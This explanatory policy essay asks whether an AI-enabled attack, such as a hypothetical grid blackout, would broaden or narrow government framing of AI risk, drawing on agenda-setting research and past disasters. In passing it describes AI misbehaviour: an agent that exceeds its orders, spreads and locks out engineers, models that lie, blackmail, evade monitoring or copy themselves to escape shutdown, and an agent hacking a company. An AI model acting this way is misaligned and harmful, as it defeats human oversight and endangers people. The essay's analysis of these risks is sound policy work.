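# Would an AI misuse catastrophe broaden or narrow the policy framing of AI risk?

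## What broadening and narrowing would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses several dangers, and people who work on AI policy disagree about which of them governments would focus on after a disaster. Suppose a small extremist group uses an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out long computer tasks by itself, to break into the control systems of a regional power grid in January. Homes have no heating for nine days, and 4,000 people die. Investigators conclude that the group could not have carried out the attack without the AI.

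Some writers on AI risk expect such an attack to broaden policy. Legislators and the public would see what AI can do and worry about the technology as a whole, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. Money would then go to alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Others expect the attack to narrow policy. People would come to see AI as a tool that attackers misuse, so governments would pursue attackers, restrict access to the strongest systems and protect the power grid, and would give less attention to AI systems that cause harm without an attacker.

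No catastrophe of this kind had happened by December 2026, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of arguments about how politics works, the aftermath of disasters unrelated to AI, experiments on how people assign blame, and official reactions to smaller AI incidents. The evidence about the dangers themselves is also partly indirect. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that what researchers know about risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Forecasts of how politicians would react to one of those risks are even further removed from observation.

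### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI system, as in the grid attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives nearly the same example, a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) The paper also requires that the user act against the developer's intent. The definition here omits that condition because it would exclude a state that trains its own model to plan attacks.

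The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* uses "misuse" more loosely, to include reckless deployment even where nobody wants the harm. One reason to worry about recklessness is given in the blog post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, which objects that "misuse" suggests a supervillain, when most people who add to existential risk are accepting it in exchange for a large personal benefit. But for a government, disciplining careless developers is quite different from pursuing attackers, and using one word for both would hide the shift in question.

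Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had meant any harm, and the software ran as written, but training had given the agent a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed put. The policy worry is the same fault in systems with access to bank accounts, laboratories or power stations.

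Loss of control is the policy term for AI systems acting outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or correct. One example would be the grid company's own agent copying itself to rented servers and continuing to switch lines after engineers shut down the original. Definitions differ on how bad things must get before the term applies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing ones and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for cases where control could be regained, while the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required that there be no clear way to regain it. A US Senate bill that it quotes would cover any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That wording would include a customer-service bot that ignores its script, so anyone who counts mentions of "loss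 of control" in new laws has to check how each law defines it.

Misalignment concerns a system's aims, and loss of control concerns whether people can still intervene. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that the literature often ties the two closely together, but argue that people can lose control in many other ways. Stix and colleagues include ordinary malfunctions among the causes. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could also direct an AI system to undermine human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for the possibility that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Policy texts tend to use "loss of control" where researchers would write "misalignment", so the phrase is the best available, though imperfect, sign that a law or mandate is concerned with misalignment.

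### When an attacker's agent exceeds its orders

In a variant of the grid attack, the group's messages show that it asked only for a blackout in one city for one evening. The agent found passwords that the utility shared with its neighbours, spread across the region, and locked out the engineers who tried to restore power, because restoring it would have undone the agent's task. Most of the deaths resulted from these later actions. A person intended harm, so this is misuse. The agent also pursued aims that its users did not have, and nobody could stop it for nine days. A commission of inquiry could honestly use any of the three terms in the first line of its findings.

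In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo uses cases like this to argue for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People misuse an agent by giving it a task to carry out on its own, rather than by wielding it as they would a tool, and from then on it looks much the same as a misaligned agent. Ngo argues that the technical defences are also similar. A developer can use much of the same monitoring system to catch bad users and bad models. Looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model, is close to looking for the moment when a deceptive model changes its behaviour.

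Ngo thinks the identity of the actor matters more for governance. If the worry is that terrorists will build bioweapons, publishing powerful models for anyone to download looks dangerous. If the worry is about states, the opposite may be true, because a state will have the AI anyway and defenders could use the open models. Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and would often leave open who in the group is in charge.

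Shah and colleagues keep the categories apart because the remedies differ. They want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. To address misalignment, they want to train the model under better oversight and then treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training has failed. Monitoring appears under both headings, as Ngo would expect, but much of the rest helps with only one problem. For example, checking customers' identities does nothing about a model that has learned the wrong goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) even see a conflict, arguing in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to kill people.

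The damage from narrowing therefore depends on which measures governments adopt. Monitoring systems funded after the grid attack would also give some protection against misaligned agents, but longer prison sentences for hackers would not.

### Where a policy frame shows

A policy frame is the shared account of what a problem is, what causes it and who should fix it. Researchers have to infer it from statutory definitions, agency mandates, hearing titles, reporting duties and budget lines, because they can't observe it directly.

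California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), whose text the AGORA archive of AI legislation reproduces, shows how much a definition can settle. A catastrophic risk, under this law, is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve an advanced model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
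- committing a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition already spans misuse and loss of control, since it includes both help with weapons and evading control. The clause on cyberattacks doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on whether humans were supervising. If the extremists gave their agent one instruction and then left it alone, the clause covers the grid attack. If they directed the agent's every step, a plain reading excludes the attack. After a real attack of that second kind, legislators would surely want to close the gap, and an observer could then see whether they left the clause on evading control as it was, strengthened it or cut it.

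Reporting duties have a longer reach because they determine what officials will hear about in later years. Developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is harmed. If a legislature limited such a duty to attacks by people, officials might never learn of the next deceptive model. The EU code addresses loss of control at an earlier stage by requiring developers always to assess it alongside weapons threats, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Since both sets of rules already cover loss of control, narrowing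 could happen without any repeal if officials enforced only the parts about attackers.

An agency's name is a poor guide to how it frames AI risk. The US government's testing centre for advanced AI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that also appears in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, commits it to a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", although the new name suggests a turn towards machines that outgrow human control. SSTI, a US non-profit organisation, reproduced the same phrase from the centre's 2025 mandate, when its name referred to AI rather than superintelligence.

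Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and observers disagreed about whether this broadened or narrowed its mandate. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse, ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, and quoted the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, as promising that the institute's work would not change. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI policies, describes the renaming as a broadening of the mandate. Critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* saw a pared-back institute that might leave a range of harms unaddressed. Both descriptions can be true, since the OECD was referring to the cyber threats that were added and the critics to the social harms that were dropped.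 Neither description covers misalignment, which Kyle (2025) raised in the last paragraphs of a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

Hearing titles are easy to collect and give some indication of who will testify. A hearing on "AI and grid security" draws utility executives and police, while one on "control of advanced AI" draws alignment researchers. Budget lines are stronger evidence, but their labels can also mislead, since a monitoring project listed under cybersecurity may serve both security and the control of advanced AI.

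### Attention, coverage and money

The debate often treats more attention to AI overall, a wider set of risks covered by policy, and more money for alignment as one outcome, but they can move in opposite directions. Say that in the year after the grid attack a legislature holds 40 hearings on AI, up from ten, and all the new ones deal with hackers, customer checks and infrastructure. The legislature then passes a law that limits the testing agency's work to the use of AI by hostile people. The agency's tests for loss of control no longer have a legal basis, and its director moves the eight people who ran them to intrusion detection because they know the models best. Attention, measured by hearings, has quadrupled, while the range of risks covered has shrunk and spending on alignment has fallen, without anyone having to decide that misalignment was unimportant.

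Legislators can also add loss of control to a list of risks without funding work on it, and a foundation can double its alignment grants while the public is thinking about something else. A poll that finds more worry about AI after an attack is therefore evidence about public attention, but it doesn't show whether policy has broadened.

### Absolute and relative narrowing

Funding is also hard to interpret, because alignment can receive more dollars but a smaller share of the total. The figures below show an invented public budget for AI risk, in millions of dollars. In every version, the total triples after the attack.

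| | Misuse | Alignment and loss of control | Other AI risks | Total | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 20% |
| After, with broadening | 185 | 75 | 40 | 300 | 25% |
| After, with relative narrowing | 230 | 30 | 40 | 300 | 10% |
| After, with absolute narrowing | 250 | 10 | 40 | 300 | 3% |

In absolute narrowing, alignment funding falls by half while total funding triples, which leaves little to dispute. In relative narrowing, the total also triples but alignment funding grows by half, so its share falls from a fifth to a tenth. This case is harder to classify because people who expected broadening could fairly cite the increase in funding, while those who expected narrowing could cite the smaller share.

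Whether the amount of funding or its share matters more depends on what is scarce. Thirty million dollars pays for more alignment researchers than twenty million, whatever the government spends on catching hackers. The share matters more when a resource can't grow quickly, such as legislators' time or the small number of people who can test a frontier model and have a security clearance. If 190 million dollars in new misuse funding draws those people away, the extra ten million for alignment may buy very little.

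Measuring the attack's effect also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that alignment's budget was already growing and would have reached 35 million without the attack. Comparing the years before and after would show a gain of ten million, even though the attack had cost alignment research five million.

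## What writers on AI risk expect a misuse disaster to do

Writers on AI risk call an event a "warning shot" if it falls short of an existential catastrophe but makes a larger future danger vivid to decision-makers. The grid attack could qualify. Both those who expect it to draw governments' attention to misaligned AI and those who expect the opposite argue mostly from the invasion of Iraq and the COVID-19 pandemic.

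### The Iraq War and the case for broadening

Before September 2001, several groups were competing to shape the foreign policy of US President George W. Bush. One, centered on a think tank called the Project for the New American Century, wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Its members and allies included Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, but it was not winning. Bush had campaigned against nation-building, the State Department disliked acting without allies, and other senior officials cared more about Russia, China or domestic affairs.

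Then al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington. Bush kept asking whether Iraq was involved, and it wasn't. But the attacks seemed to confirm the faction's view that rogue states endangered Americans and that the United States should use its power against them. Iraq had once made chemical and biological weapons and had stopped cooperating with inspectors, so a war was now much easier to argue for. Officials were also thinking about worse attacks. Cheney worried about war games in which terrorists released smallpox in an American city and millions died. Ordinary voters hadn't been asking for an invasion, and most of the pressure came from inside the government.

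Some AI safety researchers think a misuse disaster could work the same way. An extreme attack might empower officials who already worry about an AI takeover, or about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow. The grid attack would only have to fit these officials' general view that AI is dangerous and its developers are moving too fast; they wouldn't have to show that it involved misalignment.

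The researchers who draw this parallel with the Iraq War also treat it as a warning. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, the occupiers dismissed most of the Iraqi army and government, and the war's failure hurt politicians who had supported it and helped opponents such as Barack Obama. A faction worried about AI takeover could likewise choose bad policies or carry them out badly, and its failure could discredit work on alignment for years.

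Others in the debate doubt the parallel. Some point to oil, and to reports that the administration was planning for Iraq before the attacks. If they are right, the war had material interests behind it that alignment research lacks. Others point to the State Department's plans for governing Iraq after the war, which did little to prevent the chaos. Advocates of AI safety have few detailed plans for the weeks after a disaster.

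A more recent case suggests that an event can help a policy's opponents more than its advocates. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model with relatively little computing power, supporters of US chip export controls argued that each chip was now worth more, so the controls mattered more. They had a good argument, but the news probably helped their opponents because it made the existing controls look futile.

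The Iraq case is also a limited precedent because officials generalised from one human enemy to another. Iraq's government resembled al-Qaeda in that it was hostile and officials suspected it of having terrible weapons. The nearest equivalent after the grid attack would be a crackdown on a rival state with powerful AI, whether or not that state was involved. Generalising from hackers to an AI system that causes harm without any hacker would be a bigger step, and the Iraq War gives no example of officials taking it.

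### AI in the wrong hands

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if built with current methods. A page of the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, describes a hypothetical in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon and AI companies treat the disaster as a reason to go faster. They say that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, the companies could argue for speed by saying that the model wasn't smart enough to notice and that smarter models are the solution.

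The scenario rests on the argument that a superintelligence that turned on humanity would succeed, leaving no time to learn from the attempt. Any disaster with survivors would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people would draw lessons about weak systems. The argument applies even more strongly to misuse, because the weak system in the scenario did exactly what the terrorist asked.

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement also expects people to get used to warning signs. Models have already lied, blackmailed and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response has been muted. A slightly more competent escape attempt next year would get little attention.

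This argument overlooks the possibility of systems between today's chatbots and a superintelligence that can act against their developers, do serious damage and still get caught. The agent that locked engineers out of the grid and went far beyond its orders would be one of them. People could then learn about misalignment from a survivable disaster, if investigators looked for it.

The supplement acknowledges that its view of the companies may be too cynical, and it fully accepts the Iraq precedent. It says politicians could use a minor AI catastrophe to get superintelligence banned, but only if people in governments around the world had prepared for it in advance. The two sides therefore mostly agree that a disaster helps whoever is ready to interpret it, but they disagree about who that would be.

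### Whether people would blame AI

In 2026, sceptics of warning shots proposed eight tests for whether an event would lead to effective action against superintelligence:

- **Likelihood:** the event is plausible given what researchers now know.
- **Timeliness:** it happens early enough to leave time for prevention.
- **Viscerality:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Suddenness:** the harm comes quickly, so that people experience a shared moment and don't adapt bit by bit.
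- **Unexpectedness:** it lies well outside what people had thought plausible.
- **Attribution:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** people turn against further AI development and don't demand more of it.
- **Available response:** a credible policy is ready, with well-placed advocates.

An AI-assisted pandemic would easily draw attention, but AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and they haven't settled where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they traced a new pathogen to one laboratory, its genome might not show that an AI had helped. The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with a model, but a company may not have kept them or may prefer to hide them. The attacker could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, or used a model that no company monitors.

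A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because doctors and officials would be using AI to fight the outbreak and to screen orders for synthetic DNA to prevent another attack. A severe pandemic could even delay the response to AI risk by absorbing governments' attention for years while AI development continued.

An attack on critical infrastructure is easier to trace to AI. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code showed that they were using AI agents. Sometimes the developer reports the misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025 after attackers used its coding agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign.

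But Anthropic's report also shows how a company can head off a backlash. The company asked why anyone should keep developing models that can do this, and answered that the same abilities make the models crucial for defence. This resembles the hypothetical reply to a bioweapon in the supplement, although the event in Anthropic's report was much smaller. If a hostile state had attacked during an international crisis, the public would probably direct its anger at that state. The sceptics concede that people might lose patience with AI-based defence if serious attacks kept getting through.

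Good attribution may help the case for broadening less than the list suggests. The logs investigators would use to prove an AI system's part in the grid attack would also contain the extremists' instructions to it, and so would establish their guilt too. The extremists would be a much more familiar culprit than the AI system.

The backlash test is harder to meet than broadening. It requires hostility to further AI development, because the people who proposed it want to stop the race to superintelligence. A government that bought AI defences for every power station and doubled its alignment budget would have broadened its policy but would still fail the test.

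### COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to study how it might evolve. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory. Then a pandemic killed millions, and nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement argues that even a remote chance of such an accident should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 this research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world.

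Soares and others had pressed the argument harder in 2022 by comparing an easy problem, gain-of-function research, with a hard one, AI. Few scientists do gain-of-function research, public money pays for much of it, and its critics saw almost no benefit from it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. They concluded that if governments couldn't manage gain-of-function research after a pandemic, nobody should count on them to manage AI after a warning shot.

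The replies in 2022 were mixed. Some people listed dangers that governments had handled, including the Y2K computer bug, the Soviet Union's leftover nuclear weapons and asteroids on a collision course. Defenders of the argument answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so even governments' best past work would fall short. Others thought it was too early to judge, because campaigners in other fields expect major legislation to take six to ten years, and the advisers who failed to persuade anyone in 2022 would be more senior by the next crisis. A British participant had found the UK government easy to influence during the pandemic. The pessimists also had evidence, since Congress had dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Joe Biden's main spending bill.

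One participant asked whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would change the pessimists' minds. Restrictions did come, but they took longer than a year. In October 2022, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that a federal advisory board had drafted a wider review of risky experiments. It would also cover pathogens that, like the COVID-19 virus, kill a small share of the people they infect but spread very fast. In May 2024 the White House adopted new rules, which were narrower than an earlier proposal. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed them to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the rules an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

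President Donald Trump went further in May 2025, when an executive order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules and prohibited federal funding for such work. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven results. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen.

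The ban was not yet fully in force in early December 2026. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gave mid-November as the planned start. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance, and keeps the 2025 suspension in place until the guidance and a new review board exist.

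So the pessimists of 2022 were wrong about the easy problem, at least in the United States. Their comparison with AI holds up better. The government stopped this research mainly by refusing to fund it, and says it needs further legislation to reach privately funded laboratories. Frontier AI companies don't depend on federal research grants, so the same method would have little effect on them. The ban also came more than six years after the pandemic began, a long time in AI development.

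Whether US policy broadened or narrowed after COVID-19 depends on where the virus came from. If it leaked from a laboratory, officials focused on the kind of accident that had happened. If it came from an animal, they acted on a different danger that the pandemic had made vivid, much as Bush did with Iraq. Either way, the rules now cover much more than coronaviruses. They ban funding for creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, published a draft policy (NIH, 2026) that would extend its biosafety oversight from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

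AI is only a minor part of the July policy. Designing a pathogen purely on a computer remains eligible for funding unless a listed foreign entity takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of barring funds for it.

The policy also somewhat supports the worry that a faction may act clumsily once it has the chance. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* excerpts a Science report in which Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules, thought officials could apply the new ones in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is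 an unlikely source of the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

### A disaster that speeds up the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a disaster could leave the race to AGI unchanged or even make it faster. Two players, such as the United States and China, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The system is worth *V* to the winner and costs *I* to deploy. It is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

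- for the player who deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the player who waits: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because waiting gives no protection from a rival's misaligned AGI, so the term cancels when a player compares the two options. Deploying first is better than waiting whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is 30, π is one half and *D* is 100. Each player prefers going first once AGI is worth more than 60, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 160. Between 60 and 160, both players would race even though they expect deployment to leave them worse off. If a disaster then convinces both players that *D* is 200, the break-even point rises to 260 but the racing threshold stays at 60, so they behave as before.

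The result gets worse if each player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. If each puts its own chance of alignment at 50% and its rival's at 40%, going first seems to protect the world from a careless competitor, and this benefit grows with *D*. With these estimates, the racing threshold falls from 40 when *D* is 100 to 20 when *D* is 200, so the disaster speeds up the race. Tan's possible warning shots include a misuse case in which people outside any government use open models to make new pathogens. On this account, such an event would matter only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system, or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains.

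The conclusion depends on which belief the disaster changes. Tan assumes that it makes players raise their estimate of *D*. If it instead made them less confident about alignment, so that π fell from 50% to 30%, the basic racing threshold would rise from 60 to 100 and both players would wait longer. A disaster caused by a misaligned system might well have that effect. A misuse disaster gives players much less reason to revise π, since the AI did what its user wanted, so the outlook in the model is worse after misuse than after misalignment.

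The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that both players face the same *D* and that second place is worth nothing. Tan contrasts it with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before a race has begun. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first, so a frightening event could help if it came early enough.

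### Treaties, and action without a disaster

Rivals could also change the payoffs by agreement. Past crises suggest that international agreements tend to follow when five conditions hold: a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main powers' interests roughly align, and a workable solution is ready. The 1986 Chernobyl accident met these conditions unusually well. Fallout drifted across Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers and had the Soviet Union as a member. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in the US, which did no harm abroad, produced no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident did not produce one either, although it received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl.

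An AI misuse disaster would probably fail to meet at least one condition. The grid attack might have a clear cause, but all the deaths would be in one country. An engineered pathogen would spread worldwide, but investigators might never prove where it came from or what part AI played. There is also no AI organization with the atomic agency's combination of expertise and membership. COVID-19 led to a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks, but the United States is not part of it and it has no enforcement powers.

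Some AI safety advocates think this discussion gives disasters too much importance. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating cars or chemicals, because their own lives weren't at stake. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten them personally, so they might treat it like a possible war once they understood the danger. Concern about AI was already growing quickly in 2026, and job losses or smaller incidents, such as an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI company Hugging Face, could add to it.

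These advocates cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. The example also counts against their case, because those governments understood the danger and built the weapons anyway. Others in the debate doubt that logic alone persuades voters, and would use vivid fictional scenarios in place of a real disaster.

If concern about misalignment is already growing without a disaster, narrowing the policy framing after a misuse attack would interrupt that growth, as well as being a missed opportunity to broaden the framing.

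### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and other disasters can provide evidence on them.

One factor is who would be ready to act. The Iraq hawks held the vice presidency and led the Pentagon, and they had named Iraq as a target years before the September 11 attacks. Advocates of alignment would need people in comparable positions and a proposal they could introduce within weeks, while the policy window was open. Companies selling AI defences and agencies that pursue hackers would also have proposals ready.

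Another open question is how far officials and voters generalise from one threat to others. After the September 11 attacks, American fear of al-Qaeda spread to Iraq. But Washington also reorganised its emergency management around terrorism, which is relevant to whether focusing on one danger leads governments to neglect others. Neither case settles whether fear of people who misuse AI would spread to AI itself. Experiments can test that directly by telling people about an attack, then asking whom they blame and what else they now worry about.

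The sides also differ on what people would demand after a disaster. The supplement predicts calls for more and better AI, while those who hope for a broader framing need at least some of the fear to turn into support for alignment or for limits on development. Laws, budgets and company statements after smaller incidents can show which of these demands officials have met so far.

The last factor is time. Supporters of broadening can point out that the United States did eventually restrict gain-of-function research, and sceptics can answer that it took six years. Which side this favours depends on how long governments would have between a misuse disaster and the arrival of AI systems that people can't control.

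## What agenda-setting research predicts

Political scientists have studied for decades why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. The "agenda" is the set of subjects that officials are giving serious attention, and agenda-setting research is the study of how subjects get onto it and how people then define them. Most of the evidence comes from fields such as transport, natural disasters and nuclear power. The theories are still relevant to an AI attack because they address how disasters are interpreted, and the writers on warning shots mostly agreed that a disaster helps whoever is ready to interpret it.

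### Proposals that already exist

John Kingdon based his multiple streams theory on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes run at once, mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often because of an event or a worrying statistic. In the second, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft proposals and criticise each other's, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The third is politics, which includes elections, shifts in the public mood and campaigns by organised groups.

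A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that large changes can pass. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. He found that they often had their solution before the problem arose. After the grid attack, an official who has spent three years arguing that cloud-computing companies should check their customers' identities will propose identity checks as the response, without first studying the attack to see which policy would help.

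Few proposals survive such a wait, because specialists have to believe that a proposal would work, and it has to fit the values of the politicians who would vote for it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used these two tests to explain why privacy received more attention than inequality in 63 AI strategy documents that the US government had collected from the years 2016 to 2020. Schiff's tentative explanation is that privacy seemed to have technical fixes, while a serious attempt to reduce inequality would have conflicted with the aim of promoting innovation.

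Alignment proposals would probably fit legislators' values, since few legislators want AI that ignores its users. They are less feasible, because researchers can't yet tell a legislator which training method would make a very powerful system safe. A legislature can pay for research or require tests for loss of control, but both would seem modest a month after 4,000 deaths. Measures against attackers, such as sanctions, longer sentences and security standards for utilities, are easier to copy from existing law. The multiple streams framework therefore suggests that the policy framing would narrow by default.

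Two of Kingdon's observations make narrowing less certain. An open policy window attracts proposals that have little to do with the event, because their supporters know it will soon close. A senator can try to attach money for alignment research to a grid security bill that is sure to pass. Success in one field can also carry over to a neighbouring one. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking and railways in 1980, after reformers had shown the idea could win. If the grid attack led Congress to require tests of a model's hacking ability before release, advocates could later ask it to add tests for loss of control to the same procedure. This broadening would take a year or two, and legislators would have to see the two dangers as similar.

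The theory explains laws better than it forecasts them. After a law passes, researchers can easily identify a policy window, a policy entrepreneur and a proposal that had been waiting. Predicting which of a dozen waiting proposals will become law is much harder. The theory's firmest prediction is that a government is unlikely to adopt a broad AI law after a misuse disaster if nobody has drafted one beforehand.

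### Who interprets the event

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and that can move an issue up the agenda. The timing matters because companies and agencies that benefit from existing policy usually prefer to deal with trouble quietly, among people they know. When everyone hears of a disaster at once, these companies and agencies can't agree on an explanation in private first, and groups with less influence get a chance to offer their own.

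The grid attack fits the definition, since millions of people would notice the power failure within a minute. AI's part in it fits less well, because the company that ran the model might find the attackers' conversations in its records days before anyone else knew about them, and could use the time to prepare its account. An engineered pathogen fits even less well, because people would fall ill over weeks and officials might spend months treating the outbreak as natural.

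Not every disaster that meets the definition changes the agenda. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, says that they work differently in different fields and that few researchers have tried to understand how. Birkland explains the differences mainly by whether a field has an organised professional community. Earthquakes and hurricanes both damage American towns, but seismologists and engineers had formed a community that used earthquakes to ask for research money and stricter building codes. Hurricanes had no comparable community, so Congress talked mainly about relief. Birkland found this difference by counting testimony at hearings.

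Alignment researchers somewhat resemble the seismologists, as a small group of experts with a technical programme and a few organisations that lobby for it. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, legislators would call them to testify. After a misuse attack that caused a blackout, they would be more like seismologists arguing for earthquake-resistant houses after a hurricane. They could make a case, since monitoring systems help against both misuse and misalignment. But legislators would hear first from utilities, police and cybersecurity companies, which have a more direct claim to expertise on the attack. If Birkland is right, misalignment would enter the discussion only to the extent that its experts had witnesses, contacts and proposals in place before the attack.

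### Accident, intent and carelessness

Organised groups still have to persuade people, usually about who or what caused the harm. "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Deborah Stone, Political Science Quarterly, 1989) analyses how they do it. A causal story is a public account of why a harm happened, which assigns blame and so points to a remedy. Stone observed that people put up with a hardship as bad luck until someone convinces them that human actions caused it and could stop it. She sorted causes into four types by whether the action was purposeful and whether anyone intended the result. The table sorts AI examples into these types.

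| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful action | Intentional cause: extremists black out a region to kill people | Inadvertent cause: a company releases a model after skipping the tests that would have shown it could attack a grid |
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: the AI agent opens the circuit breakers that the extremists told it to open | Accidental cause: a utility's own agent cuts the power, and people regard this as a freak malfunction |

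In a misuse attack, the human's part is an intentional cause and the AI's part is a mechanical one. These two causal stories are compatible because the person intends the harm and the machine carries it out. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, quotes Stone's later description of mechanical causes as things with no will of their own, "designed, programmed, or trained by humans" to produce certain results. This describes the AI in the grid attack almost exactly, but it doesn't fit a misaligned system, which produces results that the people who trained it didn't want.

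Misalignment is harder to classify. Stone counted machines that run out of control as accidents, along with earthquakes and storms. Accidents leave politicians with nobody to blame and little to do beyond helping the victims, so people who want laws on misalignment have to present it as an inadvertent cause. The game-playing agent ran to the coin's old position because of how researchers had trained it. If a developer trains a system the same way and connects it to a power station, any blackout that results is an unintended consequence of the developer's choice.

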